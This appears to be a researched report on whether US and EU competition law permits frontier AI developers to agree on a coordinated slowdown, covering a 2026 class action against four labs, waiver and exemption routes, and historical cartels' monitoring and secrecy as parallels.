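American law lets a company slow the training of its own models, but competitors who agree to slow down together take a serious legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Customers who lose money because of a violation can sue for three times their loss. Violations can also be crimes, for which executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

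In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) writes that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. He adds that even if the companies could verify that everyone had stopped, Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against taking part.

### What counts as an agreement

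Competitors can make an illegal agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to make rival cinemas charge higher prices for older films. Each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely went along, and nobody proved that they had discussed it with each other. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor joined in knowing that the others had received the same invitation.

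Competition law does, however, allow companies to watch their rivals and independently decide to do the same thing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that invading a neighbour's territory might earn "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company could have had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. A complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, not just possible.

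This leaves firms some room to slow down together. In the repeated game described earlier, two firms hold back because each expects that if it cheats, the other will start racing again. In theory, they could get there without exchanging promises. For example, Anthropic could announce a slowdown, see what OpenAI does, and speed up again if OpenAI doesn't follow. Courts call this conscious parallelism, and it is legal by itself.

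A company takes on more legal risk when it publicly states the conditions under which it would slow down. Felstead quotes a 2026 essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The FTC, which also enforces competition law, has treated some public invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted them. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had allegedly used a call with investors to offer the company's only rival a truce in their price war. Anthropic's offer concerned safety, not prices. Stating a condition adds legal risk, but conditional offers are also the kind most likely to persuade a rival to slow down.

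### Why a limit on pace resembles a limit on output

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which compares their benefits and harms to competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can answer that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. In a 2021 case, the Supreme Court cited a count showing that about 90 percent of rule-of-reason suits since 1977 had failed at the first step.

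A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, meaning that the court condemns them without considering any justification. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are another, because customers usually pay more when competitors produce less. Felstead points out that a joint pause takes much the same form, since rivals would promise each other not to develop or release new models. If a court treated the pause as a limit on output, the companies would lose regardless of their reasons for pausing.

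The companies could reasonably argue that the label doesn't fit. Under Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on research compute, the share serving customers would more than double, so subscribers could get more service while the models improved more slowly. The Supreme Court has also generally reserved *per se* treatment for restraints that courts know well, and they have little experience of agreements to slow AI research. Felstead supports the stricter view with a quotation from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), about college football on television. But the Court there went on to apply the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among the teams. (The college association lost anyway.)

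Subscribers would argue that rivals compete on quality as well as quantity, and that better models are most of what they pay for. The US government made a similar argument against American carmakers over pollution controls in 1969.

### The engineers' safety defence

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to defend their agreement on safety grounds. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its members to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee, and could approach another only if they failed to agree on one.

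The society said that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges could kill people. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It called the defence a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition was generally good for the public, so an industry that believed itself an exception should make that argument to Congress.

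AI companies would make much the same argument, that competition makes them careless and carelessness could kill people. The plainest difference is that an AI catastrophe would fall mainly on people who never bought the product. This greatly weakens the Court's reasoning that competition improves safety, along with price and quality, because buyers can choose the safer engineer. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a danger test. But the Court knew when it ruled in 1978 that a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

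The ruling does allow some cooperation on safety. The Court said that professional rules could be lawful if they regulated and promoted competition. For example, a common test for whether a model helps people build biological weapons could help customers compare products. The engineers' mistake was to defend their rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers would have to make a similar argument to defend a joint slowdown honestly.

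### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs come from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly and that this makes a subscription worth less.

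Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept any company's right to slow down by itself but object to the "shortcut" of agreeing on it together. They do not accuse the companies of inventing their fears about AI. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if private companies were left to control its safety through deals among themselves.

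The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) summarises the sequence, with Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as the acceptance. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They want triple damages, a jury trial and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

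The plaintiffs' case has some force, since Amodei invited his rivals to coordinate on pace and they answered favourably. As in *Interstate Circuit*, each rival knew that the others had seen the invitation. But the film distributors in that case carried out specific terms, whereas the replies to Amodei set none, and Musk's "Dario is right" is only an opinion. Lehane's admission is stronger evidence for the plaintiffs, although companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. His remark didn't mention SpaceXAI, so the evidence against that company is the weakest.

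The plaintiffs also trace the coordination to the July statement signed by employees of several AI companies. This argument seems weak because the signatories asked the US government to act, and since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) courts have generally protected competitors who jointly ask for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

Harm may be even harder to prove. The alleged pact was less than a week old when the plaintiffs sued, and OpenAI and Google kept releasing new models that autumn. A court would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the pact. Suppose 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a slowdown cut the value of their subscriptions by 5 percent for six months. They would have lost $60 million, and triple damages would be $180 million. The companies could afford that, though each defendant can be liable for the whole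 sum. A court order forbidding coordination would matter much more, and the plaintiffs need to show only that harm is threatened to get one.

A suit over a public signal can last for years even if the defendants win. In 2008 AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but reluctant to do so before Delta, its main rival in Atlanta. Both soon introduced the fee. Passengers sued in 2009, and a judge let the case go forward. The airlines finally won on appeal in 2018, because the evidence was consistent with each having decided independently. For an AI company that expects the decisive period to last two or three years, a win after nine years would come too late to be much help.

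News outlets had reported no ruling in *Buist* by early December. In a separate suit, ChatGPT users allege that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California kept that case out of private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The ruling offers limited guidance on agreements to slow development because the dispute concerned a supplier and its customer, and an agreement among direct rivals is easier to attack.

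### The problem with being open

Publishing a promise helps employees, rivals and journalists hold a company to it. *Buist* adds a legal risk, because a plaintiff can use the same text to show that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Felstead makes the wider point that the commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove an agreement. For example, if Anthropic and OpenAI appointed a joint inspector, the inspector's contract could be the plaintiffs' strongest evidence.

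Keeping the agreement secret could add to the companies' legal risk. A judge or jury may reasonably take hidden meetings as a sign that the companies knew they were doing something wrong. Customers normally have four years to bring a private claim, but if the companies concealed the agreement, that period may not start until the customers could have discovered it. The companies would also lose their best defence, which is that they said openly what they were doing and why.

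Asking for permission can look suspicious too. According to Stan, the complaint treats Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as a sign that he knew the conduct was coordination, and OpenAI's decision to proceed anyway as a sign of intent. The first inference is weak, because people who want to obey the law also ask whether something is legal, and punishing them for asking would discourage people from seeking advice in public. Altman's statement is more awkward for OpenAI, but he was talking about starting "the work of providing this confidence" in safety and did not say that OpenAI would agree on a pace without permission.

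### Slowing down without a pact

The legally safest course is for each company to make its own promise and keep it whatever the others do. Anthropic's delay to its next training run and OpenAI's two pauses fit this description. Each company could invite its own evaluator and publish the verdict, so that rivals would learn what they needed to know without promising anything in return. This is lawful in principle, but it puts a company at a disadvantage if no rival follows.

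The shared limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November are riskier under competition law. If the companies adopted them without a government order, they would be agreeing to cap the quality of their products, which is much closer to the plaintiffs' theory than anything Altman wrote in September.

Felstead discusses a middle course based on a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers are told and stop work on similar models. They all resume once the danger is under control. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work, and a court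 could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement. To reduce that risk, the auditor could apply the same safety test to every company but order each one to pause only over its own results.

Competitors can also work through a standards body, which writes common technical rules. Courts usually judge its work under the rule of reason if the process is fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. The proposal to approve plastic lost by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel companies from antitrust liability. An AI standards body run by three leading developers would invite the same suspicion, though less of it if smaller companies, customers and independent scientists were also voting members.

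What the body decides matters as much as who votes. It could set a method for testing whether a model evades monitoring, or a format for reporting incidents. A rule that members may not improve their models by more than a stated amount each year would be a joint limit on output, even if it were called a technical standard. A rule that no company should train a more capable model until it has passed a safety test falls between these. This is easier to defend than a fixed speed for all, because companies that pass could go ahead at different times.

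A binding law avoids most of these problems. Felstead writes that if Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a stated capability, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy. The companies could also lobby for the law together. California's SB 27 would work similarly at state level, because developers would be complying with its cap on research compute rather than an agreement with each other.

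### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei said it would help if the US government mediated safety talks between AI companies "or at least" enabled them. Officials would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but would not have to attend. The request concerned the second of his three steps, which includes joint limits on pace, so it makes sense that he wanted legal protection.

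Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed a federal framework with the same safety requirements for everyone but saw no need to wait for one, or for an antitrust exemption. His position is compatible with Amodei's if Altman was referring to shared testing and Amodei to agreements on pace. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, takes a view closer to Altman's. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that existing routes give the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

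The companies' later requests may be broader. They have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means building an advantage that keeps competitors out. The administration's charge has some substance, since the leaders could use a joint limit to protect their position while smaller companies struggled to meet the rules. The charge is weaker if the limit binds only the leaders, because smaller companies would then have time to catch up.

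FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while also seeking an antitrust exemption so that they can agree on limits themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. If a regulator set the limits, the companies would have less need of a private deal. But the two requests are compatible. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and a company that wants a law but doesn't expect one soon might sensibly ask for permission to coordinate in the meantime.

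Critics of market power also oppose an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". They would still let the companies hold structured talks about safety until the US government provides what they regard as real leadership.

In November, a group of antitrust experts considered the question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas an agency can withdraw bad guidance. The same expert objected to asking antitrust agencies to weigh competition against safety at all, arguing that they lack the expertise, that the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional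 Engineers* may forbid it, and that it could lead them to consider other political goals too. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly because, in their view, the leading developers' incentives do not keep the public safe.

The experts' position works well for shared tests and incident reports, but less well for a slowdown. Guidance cannot make a *per se* violation legal, and it does not prevent customers from suing. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead hopes they will specify when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. That would help the companies' lawyers, though judges could still disagree. Congress would have to be involved at some point for private companies to agree on pace with real legal protection.

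### Asking for permission

Several procedures for seeking protection already exist, and all of them require some disclosure.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies, at their request, whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have not yet carried out. The FTC gives similar advice in advisory opinions. In 2020 the Justice Department told six drug companies that it would not object if they shared information about their capacity to make antibody treatments for Covid-19, so long as they did not discuss prices. Those companies wanted to produce more, but a request to slow AI development would be much harder to approve, especially for an administration that calls the idea moat-digging.

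A 2004 law protects standards bodies that notify the government of their work. Courts must judge these bodies under the rule of reason, and a body that loses pays single instead of triple damages. The companies that take part don't get this protection. A related law covers joint research ventures, but it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict a member's separate research, as a promise to slow down mainly would.

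The closest equivalent to Amodei's waiver is a little-used section of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government direct industry in emergencies. If the president finds a direct threat to national defence, officials can bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence even against private suits. The government used this procedure for medical supplies in 2020. To apply it to AI, the government would have to argue that faster progress itself threatens national defence, and nothing suggests that the current administration would do so.

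| Route | What the companies would have to disclose | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The whole plan; the request and reply become public, with some confidential details withheld | Customers and states; the Justice Department if it changes its mind |
| FTC advisory opinion | The whole plan; the request and opinion normally become public | Customers and states; the FTC if it withdraws the opinion |
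| Notice by a standards body | The body's identity and the nature and scope of its work | Anyone, but the body pays only single damages |
| Defense Production Act agreement | The agreement, plus a full transcript of meetings that an official chairs | Almost nobody, if the companies stay within its terms |
| A law that sets the limit | Whatever the law requires, such as audited compute figures | Nobody, for doing what the law requires |

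These routes would suit a public commitment quite well but not a private one, because the companies would have to write down the terms precisely enough for an official to assess them. They could still keep training methods and model weights confidential. A company serious about a joint limit could apply for a business review letter now. Even a refusal would show which parts of the plan the government considered illegal.

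### European law

An agreement among American companies can also break European Union law if it affects customers there. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is more explicit than the Sherman Act, because its examples of forbidden agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint limit on AI progress is close to a textbook case of limiting technical development. The European Commission fined German carmakers on this ground in 2021.

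The EU also prohibits "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. Exchanging training schedules at a single meeting could count as a concerted practice. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

European law offers a clearer way to plead public benefits. Article 101(3) allows an agreement that contributes to technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided that every restriction is indispensable and substantial competition remains. In 1999 the European Commission used it to approve a plan by washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. AI companies could argue that avoiding a catastrophe also benefits consumers, but they would have to show that no milder measure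 would work. The requirement that substantial competition remain is also a problem, because a slowdown is most useful when every leading developer joins it, though the companies could still compete on price, service and safety.

Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, though the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. Favourable guidance would not protect them in an American court, so a worldwide agreement would need clearance in both the EU and the United States.

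## Secret agreements in other industries

Two of the closest parallels to a secret pact to slow AI development come from the car industry, where competition authorities accused rival manufacturers of agreeing to hold back technology that cleans exhaust. Most other secret agreements that have come to light concerned prices and sales, but their members also had to check whether rivals were keeping their word, and some built elaborate systems to do so.

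### American carmakers and smog

In the 1960s car exhaust caused about 60 percent of American air pollution, and the US government encouraged carmakers to develop remedies together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming that they had instead worked together to delay pollution controls. TIME's *Autos* reported that the alleged delay went back to 1953 and that the suit listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators.

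The companies had openly agreed in 1955 to share their patents on pollution controls. According to the government, they also secretly agreed to fit new devices only on a common date. The patent agreement would have made such a pact easier to keep. A company that invented a better device had to share it with its rivals, so it gained little by being first. In the notation of the earlier two-firm example, T would have been hardly larger than R. The companies also didn't need inspectors, because anyone could see a new device by looking under the bonnet.

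Independent manufacturers upset the carmakers' timetable anyway. In early 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices made by the independents, and this approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers soon announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

A grand jury studied the evidence for 18 months without charging anyone with a crime. In October 1969 the companies settled the civil case, admitting nothing and paying no fine, through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. Several local governments wanted an admission, which would have helped them claim triple damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms, according to the U.S. District Court's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970).

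A group of states alleged in a complaint to the U.S. Supreme Court that the conspiracy had harmed their citizens' health and welfare, but nobody established how large the harm was. In the damages litigation that followed, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay.

According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators. A revised version, the U.S. District Court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), banned agreements to delay emission-control devices. For five years it also let Justice Department officials read the companies' records and interview their staff. Inspectors verifying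 an AI slowdown would need much the same powers, although here their purpose was to check that the companies had not agreed to slow down.

### German carmakers and the AdBlue tank

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Many diesel cars remove some of these gases by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea, into the exhaust. Injecting more AdBlue can remove more of the gases, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. On 25 June 2009 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on tanks of 8 to 10 litres, enough for 10,000 kilometres, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021).

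These figures assume that a car uses 0.8 to 1 litre of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres. A car that used 2 litres per 1,000 kilometres would empty a 10-litre tank in 5,000 kilometres. Limiting the size of the tank was therefore an indirect way to limit exhaust cleaning, much as a cap on research compute is an indirect way to limit AI progress. The companies knew they could sometimes clean exhaust better than the law required, and they signalled to each other that they would not try.

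Their engineers discussed all this at regular technical meetings called "circles of five", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?*. BMW denies that the talks were secret. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, its spokesman Rebstock says the companies openly told the oil industry and their trade associations that they wanted a convenient network for refilling AdBlue. Car buyers heard about the working groups in 2017, when Der Spiegel exposed them, according to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*.

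The companies exchanged figures on the tank size, range and AdBlue consumption of their models, so each could see what the others planned. But they never adopted a common tank. Their tanks stayed much larger than the agreed size, and BMW fitted two tanks in most of its diesels. On 1 October 2014 the companies accepted that they would not agree on a uniform size. The case is therefore poor evidence that a secret slowdown can hold. The Commission could still punish the companies, because under European law an agreement of this kind is illegal even if nobody carries it out. The Commission did not determine whether their cars cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, so the harm to the public is uncertain.

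Daimler reported the agreement to the Commission in December 2015, more than a year after it ended. In return it received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €727 million, according to the European Commission. Volkswagen came forward seven months after Daimler, received a 45 percent reduction for its cooperation and paid about €502 million. BMW did not apply for leniency and paid about €373 million. The Commission reduced all the fines by 20 percent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development.

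Members of an illegal secret agreement can betray each other by confessing as well as by cheating. An AI developer that joined one would face both risks, and the risk of a confession would last for years after the slowdown ended. Members of a public agreement could reveal only a breach, because the agreement itself would already be known.

### Whether the comparison with cars holds

Both groups of carmakers were accused of withholding improvements that would have protected the public. Cleaner exhaust helps everyone who breathes the air, and there is little reason to fear getting it too soon. More capable AI could also bring large benefits, such as new medicines, but it carries risks that its developers do not yet know how to control. If a slowdown gives them time to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, people outside the industry benefit too, whereas the carmakers' customers and neighbours gained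 nothing comparable from the alleged delays.

The harm therefore doesn't carry over directly to AI, but AI companies face the same temptation. AI safeguards cost money, as pollution controls did, and rivals meeting in private could agree to spend less on them. If they agreed, for example, that none would hold back a model for more than two weeks of safety tests, each would save money without losing customers to a more careful competitor. An outsider who knew only that the companies were meeting could not tell this agreement from one to slow down training. Even a real slowdown might partly serve to let the companies sell their existing models for longer.

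In *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the carmakers, the European Commission did not object to joint minimum requirements for the quality of parts, since each company could still set stricter ones. Similarly, an agreement on minimum safeguards leaves every AI developer free to do more. The danger is an agreement to do no more than the minimum. A cap on research compute also limits what each company may do, so its supporters have to show that the research it prevents is dangerous, which they can hardly do while denying that the agreement exists.

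### Counting lysine and citric acid

Price-fixing cartels provide the best evidence that rivals can check on each other in secret. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) used European Commission decisions to examine about 20 cartels and found that they put far more effort into monitoring sales than prices.

In 1992 the producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on a price but not on how much each of them would sell. The price rose to 98 cents a pound, then fell to 68 cents by March 1993 as the agreement collapsed. Late that year they added a sales quota for each company, and from then on the cartel was highly effective. A general promise among AI developers to go more slowly would resemble the 1992 agreement, because no company would have its own limit to keep to.

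The five lysine companies sent their sales figures each month to Kanji Mimoto of the Japanese producer Ajinomoto, who turned them into "scorecards" for their quarterly meetings. A parallel cartel in citric acid had a similar system. Its members reported their sales to the office of their trade association's president by the seventh of each month, and the office telephoned everyone with the figures for each company and region. Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American company that belonged to both cartels, told the other lysine producers that Swiss accountants audited its citric acid figures every year.

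A cartel member that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy from members that had sold less than theirs. In 1991 the citric acid producer Haarmann & Reimer was due to buy 7,000 tons from ADM but was reluctant. The cartel's chairman, an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, warned that a refusal would destroy the trust the cartel depended on, and Haarmann & Reimer eventually complied. In most cases the monthly figures gave a company time to slow its sales before it owed compensation.

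Members kept harsher measures in reserve. When the Korean company Sewon demanded a lysine quota of 50,000 tons instead of 37,000, ADM threatened to cut prices in the United States and sell five times as much in Korea. Ajinomoto also threatened to file an anti-dumping complaint in Europe, and Sewon gave in.

In cartels, compensation seems to have worked better than retaliation. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that international cartels with compensation schemes were less likely to fall apart, while retaliation against suspected cheats made a break-up more likely. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz) shows that under some conditions companies will report their sales truthfully and pay compensation based on those reports, even though rivals cannot observe the sales.

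AI developers could use a similar rule. If a company used 17 percent of its compute for research when its cap was 15 percent, its cap for the next period could be 13 percent. This would correct a small breach, or an error in the audit, without causing developers to resume racing.

The lysine producers did not always report their figures honestly. The Korean producer Cheil later said that it had consistently understated its sales to the others. A memo from January 1994 records that Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the auditors. A year later, the members met in Atlanta and were pleased that their reported sales differed very little from their quotas, though some of those figures may have been false. The cartel evidently tolerated some lying, but an AI agreement might not, because one hidden training run could matter much more than a few thousand tons of lysine.

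An insider ended the lysine cartel by helping the FBI record its meetings, in one case with a camera hidden in a lamp (U.S. Department of Justice). ADM pleaded guilty, and prosecutors played the tapes at the trial of three of its former executives (U.S. Department of Justice speech, 2000). The victims were lysine buyers, who spent over $600 million a year on it worldwide.

Between 1992 and 1994, competition from Chinese producers outside the citric acid cartel cut its share of world output from 70 to 52 percent, and members began accusing each other of cheating. They had good monthly figures, but their trust in each other still broke down once the agreement was worth less.

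### AC-Treuhand and other go-betweens

Some cartels hired an outside firm to check that members kept to their agreements. The Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand served producers of organic peroxides and heat stabilisers, both used in making plastics. PYMNTS reports that it hosted meetings in Zurich for the stabiliser companies, collected and supplied sales data, and monitored whether the companies kept to their agreements. Its services included auditing the figures that companies reported, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. In the peroxides cartel, it also kept the written agreement in its safe and reimbursed members' travel costs so that the trips would not appear in their accounts.

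A cartel member that supervised the others risked being treated as the ringleader, and could then lose its chance of immunity. *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (European Law Blog, 2015) gives this as the reason for hiring an independent firm. AC-Treuhand, one such firm, also had no chemical sales to hide. METR would be in a similar position if it confirmed to OpenAI in confidence that Anthropic had kept a promise.

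Other cartels revealed even less. Plasterboard makers gave their quarterly sales to a consultant who returned only the total. Producers of isostatic graphite, a material used in industrial machinery, passed a calculator around the table and each added its own sales. A company could then work out its own share of the market but nobody else's. If its share fell unexpectedly, it might suspect cheating but could not tell who was responsible. Harrington finds it unclear how well such a system could enforce an agreement. AI developers could total their research compute in the same way, but would have the same difficulty finding out who had exceeded a limit.

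Records were more useful when a cheating member did not control them. Makers of sorbates, which are food preservatives, compared the Japanese members' reported sales with Japan's export statistics and found that some sales were missing. The Japanese companies had no equivalent figures for the German member, Hoechst, so they had to trust it more than it had to trust them. In the carbonless paper cartel, one company let a suspicious rival's employee audit its sales on site.

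Cartel members could disagree about what counted as cheating even when their records were accurate. Producers of graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces, had agreed that larger electrodes should cost more. The Japanese company Showa Denko then introduced a 28.75-inch electrode at the price of the 28-inch one. The cartel's leaders told it to charge the 30-inch price or stop selling the product, and it stopped. An AI developer that trained a model just below an agreed compute threshold would provoke a similar dispute.

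AC-Treuhand's secrecy failed when a member of the heat stabiliser cartel confessed. Noerr's *European Court of Justice landmark ruling establishing liability of cartel facilitator* reports that the European Commission imposed two fines of €174,000 on the consultancy, after only a symbolic fine in the peroxides case. The consultancy appealed, arguing that it did not operate in the chemical markets, but the European Court of Justice rejected the appeal in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). According to Wired-Gov's *Antitrust* (2015), the court also confirmed that the consultancy's service contract was itself an illegal agreement. An evaluator that secretly policed an unlawful pact between AI developers would therefore take a legal risk of its own.

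### How long secret agreements last

Harrington gives official dates for cartels in 23 industries. The median lasted a little over six years, counting the longest-running cartel where an industry had several. Seven lasted ten years or more. He also reports how often members of 12 cartels checked on each other, and half of these did so at least monthly. The table shows eight of the cartels:

| Product | Official dates | Approximate length | How often members checked |
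|---|---|---|---|
| Organic peroxides | 1971–1999 | 29 years | Quarterly |
| Sorbates | 1978–1996 | 18 years | Twice a year |
| Carbon and graphite products | 1988–1999 | 11 years | Weekly or monthly |
| Vitamins A and E | 1989–1999 | 9 years | Weekly and quarterly |
| Graphite electrodes | 1992–1998 | 6 years | Two or three times a year |
| Lysine | 1990–1995 | 5 years | Monthly |
| Citric acid | 1991–1995 | 4 years | Monthly |
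| Zinc phosphate | 1994–1998 | 4 years | Monthly |

Cartels that checked more often did not last longer. The two that lasted longest checked fairly rarely, perhaps because their members trusted each other more or had less to gain by cheating, but eight cases are too few to tell.

These numbers also come only from cartels that authorities caught and successfully prosecuted. Harrington warns that other cartels may have been different, and that the ones he studied may have been caught because they were less effective. Agreements that collapsed within weeks would seldom have led to a case. Cartels that kept monthly scorecards also left better evidence for prosecutors than those that relied on an informal understanding, so the survey probably makes careful monitoring look more common than it was.

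The lifespans may partly reflect how quickly the authorities caught the cartels. In *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (1991), Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated that an American cartel's chance of being caught in a given year was at most 13 to 17 percent. If that chance were a steady 15 percent, a cartel that never broke up by itself would last 6.7 years on average, close to the median in Harrington's survey.

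Six years would be more than enough for the extra year or two that Amodei wanted for safety work. But price-fixing earns cartel members money every month, which gives them a strong reason to continue. AI developers that slowed down would lose sales and prestige, and in return would reduce a risk that never appears in their accounts. They would therefore probably keep a secret promise for less time than cartels last.

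### What secrecy made possible and what it cost

Secrecy let competitors exchange detailed figures they would never have published, and it kept the people the agreements harmed from objecting. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Hoffmann-La Roche kept fixing vitamin prices as part of a cartel even while it was pleading guilty to fixing citric acid prices.

To keep the agreements secret, members had to deceive their own staff. ADM did not tell its sales force because, as one executive put it, a salesman could join another company and "turn in the top people at ADM". But salespeople who did not know about the agreement kept undercutting it. ADM's best salesman offered a customer a price of $1.13 and lost his job. The makers of isostatic graphite eventually told their sales staff, accepting that more people could expose them.

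AI developers would have the same problem on a larger scale. A company could hardly stop a big training run without telling the researchers and engineers who had planned it. If it invented a reason for the delay, they might look for ways around the supposed obstacle. If it told them the truth, many people would know about the pact, and any of them could report it.

Cartel members also had to avoid behaviour that looked suspicious. Zinc phosphate producers took turns supplying their largest customer, the Finnish company Teknos, but varied the order so that it would not notice a pattern. Large purchases between competitors could also attract attention. A secret agreement between AI developers would similarly have to avoid a published audit timetable, or any other routine that would let outsiders notice a missed check.

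Some of these problems arose because the agreements were illegal rather than because they were secret. A cartel member cannot ask a court to enforce the cartel's quotas, even if the terms are well documented. If a government approved a confidential agreement between AI developers, the developers could sign enforceable contracts, brief their staff and hire an auditor without fear of prosecution. The public would still have to trust that the agreement limited dangerous research rather than safeguards.

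## Published and audited agreements in other industries

Publishing an agreement avoids many of the problems that secret cartels had, but it doesn't ensure that the parties comply. American chemical makers published a code of conduct, but for more than a decade they were not required to have independent auditors check whether they followed it. American nuclear operators, by contrast, inspected each other closely but kept the results from the public.

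### A code without an inspector

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of careful chemical companies along with careless ones, because most people did not distinguish between them. The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a public programme of ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. Every member had to adopt it.

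King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. For example, members had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could do by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so at the time of the study.

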